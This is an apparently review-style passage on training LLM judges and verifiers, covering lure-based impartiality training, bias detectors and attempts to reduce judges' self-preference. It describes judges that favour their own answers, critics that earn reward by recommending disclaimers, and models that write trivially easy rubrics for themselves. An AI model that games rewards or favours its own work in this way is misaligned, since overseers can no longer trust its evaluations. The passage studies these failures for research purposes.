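Wu and Raghunathan also tried DeepSeek's approach, but they had no access to DeepSeek's meta-verifier, so they used GPT-5.2 to grade the verifier's feedback. This had little effect. The result is only weak evidence against DeepSeek's approach, because GPT-5.2 had not learned from expert grades of such feedback. But it suggests that adding a strong model as a second checker can't replace expert grades or reference solutions.

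For proofs, a formal proof checker can serve as the answer key. In *LeanPRM*, Lafuente-Mercado, Rahman and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write each step of a proof both in ordinary language and in the formal language of Lean, a program that checks proofs. If Lean rejected a step, a language model decided whether the mathematics was wrong or only the formal code. This produced 10,634 proofs with a label on every step, without human annotation.

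A small Qwen3 model trained on these Lean-based labels marked every step correctly in 74.7% of held-out proofs, up from 48.2%. Training on an older set of human-labelled solutions raised the figure to only 60.3%, but this comparison favours the Lean-based data because the test proofs came from the same source. The Lean-based labels also gave better results on three of four outside benchmarks.

Lean's verdicts are exact, but the labels also depend on the language model that interprets its rejections. When Claude Opus 5 checked 30 rejected steps from each of the two largest categories of supposed mathematical error, it rated 13 in each category as sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues agree that most of these were correct steps with faulty formal code. Many negative labels may therefore be wrong, unless Opus was too lenient towards proofs written by other Claude models.

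### Tasks without a right answer

A meta-verifier needs a clear answer about whether an error is real, and even in mathematics there isn't always one. Of the 95 valid proofs in *AdvancedMathBench* that GPT-5.5 rejected, it was too strict on 94, often because it treated a customary omission as a mistake. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the same problem in research mathematics, where models mistake a field's unstated conventions for errors. Experts can teach a model these conventions because mathematicians in the field largely share them, but people agree much less about what makes a good essay or a kind reply.

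For such tasks, the nearest thing to a known answer is a record of which response someone preferred. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) used these records in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* to train DeepSeek-GRM, a judge that writes its own criteria before scoring. They also trained a second model to predict whether a judgment picks the preferred response. The judge evaluates each case 32 times, and the second model keeps the 16 judgments it rates highest. The average score on four benchmarks rose from 67.9 with one judgment to 71.0 with all 32 and 72.8 after filtering, so repeated judging accounted for more of the gain than the filter did.

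The second model learns only whether the verdict matched the recorded preference, so it can reward a judge for picking the right response for a bad reason. DeepSeek later tried to correct this fault in its proof verifier. A recorded preference also can't easily replace the reference solution in Wu and Raghunathan's method, because it shows which response won but not why. When Liu and colleagues told their judge which response was preferred, its critiques sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks.

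Written criteria can supply some of the missing reasons. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) recommends rubrics based on expert guidance that list the essential facts, reasoning steps and common mistakes for each task, with more weight on the important items. A checker can then assess each criterion separately. However, *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for meeting its own criteria may write a few that are trivially easy to satisfy. To counter this, it also scores the answer against an outside rubric.

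Kimi K2 is a large Chinese model whose developers use a critic to compare its responses to open-ended requests. Throughout training, the critic also learns from tasks whose answers a program can check, which the developers expect to improve its judgment on open-ended requests. This is plausible for skills such as spotting a contradiction, but less so for style, since checking sums doesn't teach a critic whether a disclaimer is welcome.

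Another option is to reward a critic when its advice improves the answer. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) includes such a reward, based on a judge that compares the original and revised answers without seeing the critique. Hiding the critique prevents persuasive wording from influencing the judge directly. But the judge is still a language model with its own preferences. If it favors answers with disclaimers, a critic can earn the reward by recommending one.

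Many open-ended answers contain some claims that experts can check. A doctor can confirm that a chatbot recommended the wrong dose, and a meta-verifier trained on doctors' grades could learn to recognise valid complaints about doses. If the complaint is that the reply sounds cold, the same training would teach the meta-verifier what those doctors consider cold, and patients may disagree with them.

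## How are judges trained to ignore irrelevant features of an answer?

A judge that can find errors may still choose the worse of two answers because it is longer, sounds more confident or cites a source. Impartiality training works on this weakness with a simple recipe:

1. Take two answers to the same question, one of them known to be better.
2. Add a lure to the worse one, meaning something attractive that has no bearing on its quality.
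3. Reward the judge for choosing the better answer anyway.

*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, and a method for training judges to ignore irrelevant features. In one example from the benchmark, one answer says that 0.9 is greater than 0.11, while the other says the opposite and cites the "Principles of Numeric Hierarchy (Vol. 4)". The judge earns the reward only if it picks the first answer, and the training method is based on the same idea.

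### Errors and biases

Zhou and colleagues distinguish judgment errors from judgment biases. A judge makes an error when it lacks the knowledge or reasoning to assess an answer, for instance by accepting that the square root of 36 is 7. It shows a bias when its verdict changes with the answers' irrelevant features (Z) or the context in which it reads them (C), even though the quality of the answers (Q) stays the same.

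To tell the two apart, the researchers compare verdicts on the same pair with and without a lure. They began with pairs that people had already compared, 500 for each of 12 biases, and added the lures in four ways:

| Category | Biases | How the lure works |
|---|---|---|
| Superficial quality | Length, authority, beauty (attractive formatting), assertiveness, sycophancy, sentiment, concreteness | Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrites both answers, adding the feature to the worse one and weakening it in the better one |
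| Context | Bandwagon, superficial reflection | The prompt claims that most people prefer the worse answer, or a phrase such as "wait, let me think" comes just before it |
| Presentation | Position | The worse answer comes first |
| Diversity | Gender, race | The better answer opens with a statement such as "I am a woman" |

Rewriting can accidentally turn the worse answer into the better one. The researchers therefore had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the rewritten answers and dropped pairs where its choice differed from the original human choice. This left 4,504 pairs. Two human annotators checked 100 of the rewritten pairs and found that 95 had the intended feature and 97 kept the original order of quality.

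The main measure is the bias sensitivity rate, the share of originally correct verdicts that become wrong when a lure is added. If a judge gets 80 of 100 pairs right and adding lures makes 20 of those verdicts wrong, its rate is 25%. The rate was 10.2% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 26.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and 42.4% for Prometheus-7B, a model built specifically for judging. Accuracy on pairs without lures was a poor predictor of this rate. Two scoring models were both right about 83% of the time on such pairs, but their rates were 11.4% and 23.3%.

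Some of these changes are just instability. With lures present, 384 of Claude's correct verdicts became wrong, but 291 of its wrong ones became correct, so its accuracy fell by only two points. Qwen2.5-7B shifted much more clearly towards the worse answer, with 886 correct verdicts becoming wrong and 416 wrong ones becoming correct.

### Training with lures

For training, Zhou and colleagues used a different set of pairs and a different model, GPT-4o. It wrote new bad answers that contained subtle errors and displayed one of the superficial features, and the good answers were left unchanged. For position and context, the researchers changed the order of the answers or the prompt, as in the benchmark. GPT-4o then checked that the good answer was still better, and the researchers removed the 11.9% of examples that failed. A second checker, Qwen3-235B, agreed with GPT-4o's decisions 83.7% of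 the time.

A judge that writes out its verdict is trained in two stages. It first learns to imitate GPT-4o's reasoning on 100 examples per bias. It is then trained with GRPO, which gives a reward of 1 for a verdict that matches the label and 0 for one that doesn't, and deducts 0.5 for the wrong format. Ordinary pairs outnumber pairs with misleading irrelevant features by four to one.

A judge that outputs only a score has no reasoning to train. It learns by contrast instead, comparing one good answer with several bad ones at once. If s⁺ is the score of the good answer, s⁻ that of the ordinary bad answer and s₁, s₂ and so on those of the bad answers with lures, training minimises

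−log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / ( exp(s⁺/τ) + exp(s⁻/τ) + Σ exp(sᵢ/τ) ) ].

The fraction is the good answer's share of the total, and τ, here 0.5, controls how strongly score differences affect that share. Suppose the good answer scores 2, the ordinary bad answer 1, and a single bad answer with a lure 1.5. The good answer's share is then 0.67 and the loss is 0.41. If the judge learns to score the answer with the lure at 0, the share rises to 0.87 and the loss falls to 0.14.

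The table below compares this training with training on ordinary pairs. For the judge that writes verdicts, the two methods differ only in the pairs used. For the scoring judges, training on ordinary pairs also uses an older objective, which requires the good answer's score to exceed the bad one's by a set margin. The last column averages four general tests of judging: RewardBench, JudgeBench, RMB and RM-Bench.

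| Judge | Training | Bias sensitivity | Accuracy without lures | Accuracy with lures | General tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdicts | None | 26.9% | 71.8% | 61.4% | 52.6% |
| | Ordinary pairs | 20.7% | 73.1% | 64.9% | 64.3% |
| | With lures | 10.8% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 62.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, scores | Ordinary pairs | 33.3% | 77.0% | 56.9% | 72.9% |
| | With lures | 12.2% | 75.5% | 80.5% | 73.0% |
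| Llama-3.1-8B, scores | Ordinary pairs | 31.2% | 79.8% | 60.0% | 72.4% |
| | With lures | 9.3% | 77.2% | 83.7% | 72.4% |

Bias sensitivity fell by about half or more in every comparison, with little loss of general accuracy. The loss was clearest on JudgeBench, where all three judges scored 2.6 to 4.0 points lower than after ordinary training. Using more lures didn't help. When Qwen's training contained as many pairs with lures as without, its bias sensitivity was slightly higher, at 11.9%, and its accuracy on RMB fell from 60.7% to 53.2%.

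Most of the improvement came from the pairs and from rewarding correct verdicts. Imitating GPT-4o's reasoning lowered Qwen's bias sensitivity only from 26.9% to 26.4%, while GRPO without that first stage lowered it to 12.7%. For the scoring version, the older objective reached 14.4% with lures, close to the contrastive objective's 12.2% with them. Without lures, the contrastive objective reached only 30.4%.

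### Ignoring a lure or distrusting it?

An impartial judge should be equally accurate with and without the lures, but all three trained judges did better with them. Based on an estimate from the published rates, the lures turned about 350 of the written-verdict judge's correct verdicts wrong and about 590 of its wrong verdicts correct. The judge may have learned to treat a confident tone or an impressive citation as a sign of a bad answer, because these features always marked the worse answer in the lured training pairs. The rewriting may also have made some bad answers easier to spot. Adding the same features to the better answers could separate these explanations, but Zhou and colleagues did not report such a test.

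A related experiment shows that the first explanation is plausible. In *Making Bias Non-Predictive*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer multiple-choice questions accompanied by a claim such as "90% of people choose B". When the claim always pointed to a wrong answer in training, Qwen3-4B learned to go against the claim instead of ignoring it. The share of its answers that stayed the same after a misleading claim rose from 63.6% to 84.2%, but when the claim pointed to the correct answer, that share fell from 90.4% to 71.2%.

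Wang and colleagues' remedy is to make the claim useless as a clue. In their main method, it points to the correct answer half the time and to a wrong one the other half, so neither following nor opposing it improves accuracy. GRPO then uses these rewards, plus a small bonus for the right format:

| | Model answers correctly | Model answers wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| Claim points to the wrong answer | 1 + γ₁ | −γ₁ |
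| Claim points to the correct answer | 1 | −γ₂ |

Here γ₁ and γ₂ are positive numbers that the researchers choose, and the table assumes two options. The model gets no bonus for agreeing with a correct claim, since that might teach it to follow the crowd. Wang and colleagues conclude that the best strategy is to ignore the claim entirely. This is true for a model that knows the answer, but not always for one that is unsure. Suppose it gives option A a probability p of being correct and the claim favours B. Choosing A earns more on average if

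p(1 + 2γ₁) > (1 − p)(1 + γ₂).

This reduces to p > ½, the rule an impartial model would follow, only when γ₂ = 2γ₁. If γ₂ is smaller, an unsure model gets the most reward by siding against the crowd. Balanced data makes the claim useless for predicting the answer, but the rewards need to be balanced too.

The method came close to its goal. With the balanced claims, the trained Qwen3-4B kept its answer 80.0% of the time when the claim was misleading and 89.7% when it was correct, almost the same as the 90.4% before training. Its accuracy on questions without any claim rose from 77.0% to 84.4%.

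### How far does the training transfer?

Wang and colleagues trained only on bandwagon claims, then tested the model on three other cues: an appeal to authority, a piece of distracting information, and the order of the options. The test questions came from subjects that the training had not covered. These are the results when the cue worked against the correct answer:

| Cue | Answer unchanged, before | Answer unchanged, after | Accuracy, before | Accuracy, after |
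|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwagon (trained) | 63.6% | 80.0% | 70.1% | 83.3% |
| Authority | 68.5% | 72.9% | 73.1% | 75.6% |
| Distraction | 40.6% | 79.7% | 45.9% | 85.0% |
| Position (correct answer second) | 38.6% | 36.4% | 47.7% | 40.9% |

The very large gain on distraction should be treated with caution. The untrained model's distraction scores are almost identical on the test set and on a separate validation set with questions from other subjects, so one set of scores may have been copied by mistake. The smaller Qwen3-1.7B improved much less, with the share of answers unchanged rising from 62.5% to 68.7%. Training transferred modestly to authority and did not help when the correct answer was in second place.

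One possible reason is that the model can read a claim about popular opinion or expert advice and argue against it, whereas the order of the options isn't a statement it could reject. Wang and colleagues examined 50 samples of the trained model's reasoning and found that in 78% the model acknowledged the conflicting cue and gave reasons for overriding it. The same analysis also shows why imitation works poorly. A model trained on written examples of independent reasoning wrote that it was reasoning independently in 89% of samples, but checked the answer in only 12%.

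The model was answering multiple-choice questions with known answers, not grading someone else's work. *FairJudge* (Yang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) trained an actual judge on a wider range of changes, including answer order, length, formatting and which model had served as the teacher. The judge's agreement with human verdicts rose from 69.6% to 76.8%, but a version without the debiasing stage reached 75.7%, so most of the gain came from the other stages. *BiasScope* (2026) automates the search for a judge's biases, so people no longer have to list the lures themselves. Training on pairs altered to include the biases it found reduced errors on RewardBench, while training on the unaltered pairs increased them.

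### A separate model that looks for bias

Developers can't always retrain the judge, especially if another company owns it. Yang, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Any Large Language Model Can Be a Reliable Judge*, instead trained a second model, the Reasoning-based Bias Detector, to check the judge's verdicts for verbosity, position, bandwagon and sentiment bias. The detector takes in the question, the answers and the verdict, then produces an explanation of whether the verdict is biased, ending with yes or no. If the result is yes, the judge receives the explanation and decides again. This repeats until the detector finds no bias or the process reaches a limit.

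To train the bias detector, the researchers collected verdicts on pairs of answers with and without a lure. A verdict counted as biased if the judge had been right without the lure and wrong with it. A teacher model wrote an analysis of each case, and the researchers kept the 1,669 analyses that reached the right conclusion. They fine-tuned detectors with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on these analyses.

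The 8-billion-parameter version of the detector raised the accuracy of eight judges by 18.5 points on average. Much of this came from a 37.2-point gain on verbosity, in an extreme test where the correct answer was a bare number and the wrong one came with a full page of working. On two outside benchmarks, JudgeBench and LLMBar, the same detector raised average accuracy on verbosity by only one or two points. The largest version raised it by 7 to 11 points.

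The detector's explanations were essential. A version trained to answer only yes or no did well on the original test, but scored zero when the researchers changed the verbosity examples so that the longer answer was always correct. It had learned to favor short answers, much as Wang and colleagues' model had learned to reject majority opinions. The version that gave explanations handled the change.

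The detector's training did not transfer reliably to other biases. When Yin and colleagues tested it on fabricated citations, confident wording and professional formatting, it made results worse in five of nine combinations of judge and bias, though it helped all three judges with fabricated citations. Having each judge review its own verdict improved results in all nine combinations. The detector also made all three judges less consistent when the answers swapped places, even though it had been trained on position bias. For Gemma 4 26B, consistency fell from 83.7% to 60.4%.

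### Why self-preference is missing from the list

None of the 12 biases in JudgeBiasBench is self-preference, and the recipe can't easily accommodate it. An answer's length is the same for every judge, so one long, wrong answer can test any of them. But an answer written by Qwen is the judge's own only when Qwen is the judge. In Zhou and colleagues' notation, length belongs to Z, a feature of the answer alone, whereas whether the judge wrote the answer depends on both the answer and the judge.

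This causes two practical problems. First, a researcher can add a false citation to an answer without changing the rest, but can't make the judge the author without having it write a new answer, which also changes the content and quality. Second, training can change how the judge writes. An answer that it wrote last month may no longer resemble what it would write today, whereas a long answer stays long. Training can therefore make the training pairs out of date.

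Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, provide evidence that it matters whether the judge wrote the answer. Five models answered questions about long passages and explained their choices, then judged their own answers against those of the others. Replacing two words of a judge's answer with synonyms made the judge less likely to favour that answer when it was wrong. The same edits had much less effect on judges that had not written the answer, so they seem to have worked mainly by removing something that attracted only the author, rather than by lowering the answer's quality.

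The researchers then tried to remove all differences in style by having each judge paraphrase its rival's answer. This made self-preference stronger. Mahbub and Feng attribute this to the judge picking the answer it agrees with once both are in its own style. Under Zhou and colleagues' definitions, a judge that chooses a wrong answer because it believes the answer is correct is making an error rather than showing bias. Impartiality training can't remove this part of self-preference, because the judge should consider whether an answer is correct.

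Researchers can inject one part of authorship into an answer, a label saying who wrote it. In Chae and colleagues' experiment, such labels changed the scores of identical story selections. Six of the ten judges both raised the score when the label said "your own" and lowered it when the label said "another language model". Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised it, and GPT-5.5 only lowered it. The effect reappeared when the judges scored research proposals, except that the "own" label lowered the score for feasibility. A developer could copy Wang and colleagues' method by attaching these labels at random, so that they are unrelated to quality. That should help when a judge sees who wrote an answer, but it wouldn't do much in cases like the medical study, where most of the bias was present with the names hidden.

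### Does resistance to lures reduce self-preference?

Training a judge to ignore irrelevant features might reduce self-preference, to the extent that the judge favours its own answers for features the training covers. For example, if a model writes long, confident, neatly formatted answers and also prefers such answers, training it to ignore length, confidence and formatting should weaken its preference for its own work. The training would not affect a preference for its own typical wording, which is not among the 12 biases. In Wang and colleagues' study, resistance to one stated cue carried over to other stated cues but not to position. It may also fail to carry over to self-preference, because an unlabelled answer doesn't state who wrote it.

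None of the studies of lures described here reports self-preference before and after training among its main results. Such a comparison would need the control that Roytburg and colleagues use, because Zhou and colleagues' training also made Qwen2.5-7B a more accurate judge in general.

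## Has training reduced self-preference itself?

Training has made some judges pick their own wrong answers less often, but whether it has made them less partial is much less certain. None of the training studies described below checked, before and after training, how the judge treated other models' equally wrong answers. Roytburg and colleagues use this control to separate partiality from ordinary misjudgment. The best-known training experiment on the subject made self-preference stronger.

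### Teaching a judge to recognise itself

In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues wanted to know whether models prefer their own texts because they recognise them. They took 500 news articles, showed GPT-3.5 one of its own summaries beside one by a person or another model, and trained it to name its own. They then tested it on new articles with two separate questions: which summary did it write, and which did it prefer? These are the results on XSUM, a collection of articles with one-sentence summaries:

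| GPT-3.5's answer | "Which did you write?" before | After | "Which do you prefer?" before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own summary, in both orders | 27% | 85% | 30% | 85% |
| The other summary, in both orders | 15% | 6% | 12% | 6% |
| Changes with the order | 58% | 10% | 58% | 9% |

Recognition and self-preference rose by almost the same amount. Both rose partly because the trained model seldom changed its answer when the summaries swapped places. Among verdicts that stayed the same in both orders, GPT-3.5 preferred its own summary 72% of the time before training and 94% afterwards, which is a large increase but smaller than the overall rise from 30% to 85%.

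The effect carried over to other articles. Training GPT-3.5 on XSUM raised the average probability it gave to its own summary from 0.43 to 0.75 when it judged summaries from a second collection, CNN/DailyMail. Training it on CNN/DailyMail raised the average from 0.58 to 0.79 when it judged XSUM summaries.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have the same effect, Panickssery and colleagues trained more copies on unrelated tasks. Some learned to pick the longer summary, the more readable one or the one with more vowels, while others learned to answer "1" every time or to answer at random. As before, copies that were better at recognising their own summaries also preferred them more. The researchers take this as evidence, but not proof, that recognition causes self-preference.

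The control tasks also suggest a simpler explanation, in which training changes a copy's answers but not what it counts as a good summary. On CNN/DailyMail, the copy trained to pick the longer summary gave its own summary a probability of only 0.17 when asked which it had written and 0.19 when asked which it preferred. It had probably learned to pick the longer text and did so for both questions, which have nearly the same wording and ask for a "1" or a "2". A copy trained to point to its own summary might likewise keep pointing to it when asked for its preference. A lower self-preference score also doesn't show that a judge has become fairer, since the largest reduction in the study came from the vowel-counting copy, whose preference for its own CNN/DailyMail summaries fell from 0.43 to 0.17.

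One Llama 2 run, trained on CNN/DailyMail, failed. The model changed its answer in more than 92% of pairs when the two summaries were swapped, and in the rest it picked its own summary about as often as the other one. It showed neither recognition nor self-preference, as the recognition account predicts, but a judge that decides almost entirely by position can't show a preference for any author. The run trained on XSUM went better. On XSUM, its recognition rose from 9% to 65% and its self-preference from 13% to 59%, but on CNN/DailyMail the order still decided about nine pairs in ten.

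Panickssery and colleagues had no gold labels for the summaries, so they could not tell how much of the preference for GPT-3.5's summaries reflected their quality. More importantly, they made judges better at recognizing their own work but never trained them to lose that ability. Improving recognition may make a judge more partial, but removing it would not necessarily make the judge fair. Two later experiments give reasons to doubt that it would.

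### Labels and shared beliefs

A judge doesn't need to recognise its own writing if the prompt names the author. Panickssery and colleagues had already tested this and found that GPT-4's preference score for its own XSUM summaries was 0.73 with correct labels and 0.32 with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels made little difference to GPT-4's scores on CNN/DailyMail and did not affect Llama 2's on either dataset.

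In August 2026, Chae and colleagues tested the effect of labels on ten newer models with the story-ingredient task, in which the judges see no text that any of them wrote. For each judge, they built 40 pairs by matching one of its own selections with another model's selection that it had scored almost equally without labels. They then showed the judge every selection labelled both as its own and as another model's. Selections scored an average of 0.43 points higher out of seven when labelled as the judge's own. Real authorship changed the score by 0.02 points, which is indistinguishable from zero, although matching the pairs by score made a small difference likely. The selections did carry traces of the models that made them, since a simple classifier could identify the right model out of the ten about half the time, but these traces did not lead to general favouritism without labels.

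This design separates accuracy from partiality cleanly, because the same item appears under both labels and its quality cancels out. It measures how a judge responds to a claim about authorship, so it gives little evidence about unlabelled text. Even if training removed a judge's ability to recognise its own prose, the judge could still favour that prose when told who wrote it. Most evaluators can leave the label out, but this is harder when a model reviews and revises its own draft, because the set-up tells the model who wrote it.

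Mahbub and Feng edited the text instead, in a study presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. Replacing two words with synonyms brought modest gains. Mistral Small chose the rival's correct answer over its own wrong one in 33.5% of cases, up from 26.8%, and Kimi K2 did so in 32.2%, up from 28.8%. Kimi's ability to recognize its own answers barely changed, falling from 67.0% to 65.9%. Similar edits to programs had mixed results. Llama 3.3 70B chose GPT-4o's correct program over its own faulty one in 50% of cases, up from 39%, after the code was restyled without changing its output, but Llama 3.1 70B stayed at 37%.

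The edits also affected correct answers. In all cases where exactly one answer was correct, six of nine judges became more accurate, but accuracy fell 2.8 points for DeepSeek-V3, which had most strongly favored its own wrong answers among the five main judges.

When the judge instead paraphrased its rival's answer to remove the difference in style, both self-recognition and self-preference rose, probably because the judge could now identify its own answer by its content. To test whether style or belief mattered more, Mahbub and Feng attached an explanation written by the judge to the rival's correct option, and one written by the rival to the judge's wrong option. The three stronger models became more likely to choose the correct option they had previously rejected, so for them familiar wording could outweigh agreement. The two weaker models became less accurate. If training removed only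 a judge's response to style, the judge would still choose answers it agrees with.

### Fine-tuning, a warning and steering

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, tried to lower the bias directly. Llama 3.1 8B compared its own summaries of 1,000 XSUM articles with GPT-3.5's. Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet supplied the gold labels by majority vote. A good remedy would reverse Llama's illegitimate votes for itself and leave alone both its legitimate ones and its votes for GPT-3.5 that the panel shared. The researchers tried three:

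- **A warning.** The prompt told the judge that evaluators tend to prefer their own outputs.
- **DPO.** They fine-tuned the judge on pairs of verdicts, with the panel's choice as the chosen verdict and the opposite one as rejected.
- **Steering.** They left the model's weights alone and added a fixed vector to its activations, the numbers that pass from layer to layer while it reads. They found one kind of vector by averaging the difference in activations between unbiased and biased verdicts. They found the other by optimisation, searching for a vector that made the desired verdicts more likely.

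The table gives the share of verdicts that each method reversed. A high figure is good in the first column and bad in the other two.

| Method | Illegitimate self-preference | Legitimate self-preference | Shared votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Averaged vector, authors hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |
| Averaged vector, authors shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authors hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
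| Optimised vector, authors shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |

The warning reversed none of the illegitimate votes. The paper also lists 100% and 88% for the warning's effect on the two groups of good verdicts. These may be the shares of verdicts that stayed the same, since it would be very odd for the warning to reverse that many good verdicts and no illegitimate ones.

Steering achieves its 97% but also changes many correct votes. The averaged vectors reverse nearly every vote that Llama casts for itself, deserved or not, which is closer to a bias against its own answers than to impartiality. The best optimised vector leaves about half the deserved votes unchanged, but it wrongly changes half the shared votes for GPT-3.5.

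DPO is much more selective, but it may still not make a judge more accurate overall. In the earlier example, the judge's answers are better in 60 of 100 comparisons, and it picks itself in 54 of those and in 16 of the other 40. At the DPO rates, training would correct about eight of the 16 wrong self-picks, but spoil about six of the 54 right ones and two of the 24 right votes for the rival. The judge would still be right 78 times out of 100. Its overall bias would drop from 0.10 to about −0.02, so the training would look like a complete success by that measure. The best optimised vector would reduce accuracy to about 56%. These estimates assume that the six cases in which the judge wrongly rejects itself don't change, since the study gives no figure for them. A judge that started with more wrong self-picks would gain accuracy from DPO.

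The gold labels are a bigger problem. When people checked 283 of the panel's decisions, they agreed with 80.2% overall, but with only 43.8% of those that marked Llama's self-preference as illegitimate. If they had to name a winner, they sided with Llama in 56% of the cases that the training was meant to correct. Reversing 97% of Llama's verdicts in these cases would lower agreement with people from 56% to about 44%, assuming the reversals were unrelated to people's judgments. DPO would lower it to about 50%.

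The panel supplied the labels for both training and testing, so the experiment shows that a judge can learn to vote as the panel does. Barzdukas and colleagues describe no separate test set for DPO, so some of the 49% may be memorisation. They also did not measure how often Llama supported other models' losing summaries, so it is unclear whether DPO made Llama less partial or only taught it which summaries the panel prefers.

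### Training on what the group would write

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Judgment Preference Bias in Large Language Models through Group-Based Polling*, do without a fixed panel. Their method, Genii, trains several models together, in the hope that each one's peculiarities will give way to what the group has in common. Although its purpose is to improve judges, the training examples are ordinary answers to instructions and contain no verdicts:

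1. Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 7B each write five answers to a prompt.
2. For each answer, the other two models also answer the prompt. A separate program turns all the texts into vectors that represent their meaning.
3. The answer's score is its average similarity to the other two models' answers.
4. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers from the whole group form a preference pair.
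5. DPO trains all three models on these pairs, collected from 7,992 prompts.

The idea is that an answer is more likely to be good if it resembles what other models would say. In a check on 200 prompts with six answers each, the answer with the highest similarity score was the one people had marked as best in over 60% of cases.

The researchers tested each judge on factual questions that it had answered wrongly and another model had answered correctly, and counted how often the judge chose its own answer. The table averages the results over three sets of questions. The last two columns show versions of the method that don't use the group's opinion, one with randomly chosen pairs and one that trains each model by itself.

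| Judge | Before | Genii | Random pairs | No group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 65.5% | 50.6% | 54.0% | 54.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39.8% | 34.7% | 45.7% | 43.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.7% | 2.6% | 3.9% | 5.7% |

Genii lowered the rate for every judge. For Qwen, though, random pairs produced about three quarters of the same reduction, even though they carry no information about what the group prefers. Gemma's results support the method better, since its rate fell with Genii and rose with both of the other versions. Llama's rate was so low at the start that there was little to correct. Llama also averaged only about 50% on general tests of judging, before and after training, so its rate was probably low because it seldom reached a firm verdict. The test prompt allowed ties, which count as not choosing oneself.

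Qwen and Gemma also became better judges in general, by three to four points on average across five benchmarks. This general improvement may therefore explain part of the fall in their rates, but it's impossible to say how much without knowing how often they chose other models' wrong answers.

A second difficulty is that training changed how the models write. All the answers in the test came from the untrained versions, so a trained judge was rejecting what it used to write. Liu and colleagues found that the old wrong answers had become less predictable to the trained models and took this as a sign of weaker bias. It could equally mean that the judges no longer wrote that way and now preferred their new style. The sizes of the changes don't match either, since predictability fell only slightly for Qwen, the judge whose rate fell the most. A test on answers written after training would help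 to settle whether the bias weakened or moved to the new style.

The largest reduction came in a group whose models all belonged to the same family. When Qwen2.5 7B trained with the 3B and 14B models, its self-preference rate fell from 65.5% to 35.0%. The 14B model improved on two sets of questions, but its rate on the third rose from 21.4% to 31.1%. The study's definition implies that the rival answers in this test came from the other members of the group. If so, the 7B model may have learned to prefer the other Qwen models' answers to its own, which would mean that family bias replaced some of its self-preference.

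### Correcting the ratings instead of the judge

*UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also relies on the group but leaves the judges as they are. It trains a small network that changes how much each verdict counts when verdicts become Elo ratings.

In an ordinary Elo system, each judge keeps a rating for every model. After a comparison, the rating R of a model changes by

K × (r − p),

where r is 1 if the model won and 0 if it lost, p is the probability of a win that the current ratings imply, and K, here 32, sets the size of the step. If two models have equal ratings, p is 0.5 and the winner gains 16 points.

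UDA replaces both K and r. The network receives numerical representations of the two answers and of the judge's own answer to the same prompt, so it can detect when a candidate resembles the judge's answer. It then sets a new K and a result anywhere between 0 and 1. For example, if the winning answer closely resembles the judge's own, the network might choose a K of 10 and a result of 0.6. The winner would then gain 10 × (0.6 − 0.5) = 1 point instead of 16. The published formula has no other term for the judge's verdict, so it is unclear how much the original verdict still affects the rating change.

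Without human labels, the network learns the adjustments that bring each judge's ratings closest to the average of all the judges' ordinary ratings.

Zhang and colleagues trained UDA on 450,000 verdicts, in which ten models judged one another's answers, then tested it on 100 new prompts with human labels. The spread between the judges' ratings fell by 63%, and the average correlation between a judge's ratings and the human ones rose from 0.65 to 0.81. On the researchers' own set of prompts, judges had rated themselves from 21% below to 56% above what the other judges gave them. UDA narrowed this range to between 15% below and 4% above.

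These are good results for a method without labels, but simply averaging the ten judges' ordinary ratings did better, with a correlation of 0.89 with the human ratings. Anyone who already has ratings from ten judges can take that average without training a network. UDA would be more useful for someone who trains it once and later has only one judge. It improves that judge's ratings, but not to the level of the group.

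The narrower range of self-ratings is weak evidence about partiality, because self-ratings are compared with the other judges' ratings, and UDA trains every judge to match those. The judges' correlation with people is more informative. In one version of UDA, Zhang and colleagues removed all information about the judge's own answer. The judges then agreed with one another even more closely, but their correlation with people dropped to 0.51, well below where it had started. The researchers call this a "false consensus".

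### When most judges share a taste

Genii and UDA both assume that the group's consensus is closer to the truth than a single judge's opinion. This works if the judges' biases point in different directions. For example, if five judges overrate an answer by two points and five underrate it by two, the average is right, and moving every judge halfway towards it halves all their errors.

Suppose that, for the request for blue items, the plain list is one point better than the answer with the disclaimer. Three judges score this correctly. The other seven overrate disclaimers by two points, so they rate the answer with the disclaimer one point higher. On average, the ten judges prefer the disclaimer by 0.4 points. If every judge moves halfway towards that average, the seven still prefer the disclaimer, now by 0.7 points, and the three that were right prefer the plain list by only 0.3 points. This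 halves the disagreement between the two groups, but the total error is still 14 points (7 × 2 before, 7 × 1.7 + 3 × 0.7 after), now spread across all ten judges instead of seven.

This fits Zhang and colleagues' mathematical argument for UDA. In a simplified model, they prove that moving judges towards their average never increases their total bias, but doesn't reduce it when all the biases point the same way. They acknowledge that UDA might reinforce a preference shared by most judges, such as a liking for long answers.

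In Genii, the models would pick up the taste from one another's answers. If two of the three models open with a disclaimer, answers with disclaimers will be more like the rest of the group's and will tend to become the chosen examples. The third model then learns to write disclaimers and may come to rate its own old, plain answers lower, which would count as less self-preference on the test.

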